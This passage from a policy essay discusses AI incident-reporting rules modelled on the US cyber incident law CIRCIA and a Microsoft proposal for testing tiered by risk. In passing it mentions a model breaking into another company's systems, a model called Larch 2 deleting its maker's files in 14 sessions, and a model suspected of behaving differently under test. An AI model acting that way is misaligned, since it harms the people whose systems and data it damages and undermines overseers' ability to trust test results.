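Lawmakers can combine voluntary and mandatory disclosure. A 2022 American law on cyberattacks, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, directs the federal cybersecurity agency to require companies in critical sectors to report major incidents within 72 hours. Companies can also report lesser incidents voluntarily. Both kinds of report receive similar legal protection. Courts cannot admit them as evidence, and regulators generally cannot base enforcement on information they obtained solely from them.

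In an AI version, the compulsory part might cover the results of required tests and serious events, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. Near misses and early suspicions would be voluntary to report. The 14 sessions in which Larch 2 deleted its maker's files might also be voluntary to report, since nobody outside the company was harmed. An engineer who suspected that the model was behaving differently under test could report it without proving it first.

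Companies would have a reason to describe serious incidents as minor ones. Lawmakers could respond by withholding protection from any company that failed to file a compulsory report, and by protecting only the report itself, not the underlying misconduct. Investigators could then still use the same facts if they obtained them from server logs or an employee.

Microsoft proposes a different mixture, in which outside scrutiny rises with the risk. Companies would test their own models, qualified third parties would assess them independently, and governments would test for the most serious dangers. The government's test would be compulsory for models at the true frontier. This would let a small public testing body concentrate on a few models, but if developers decide which models count as frontier, a company could avoid the test by classifying its model as ordinary.
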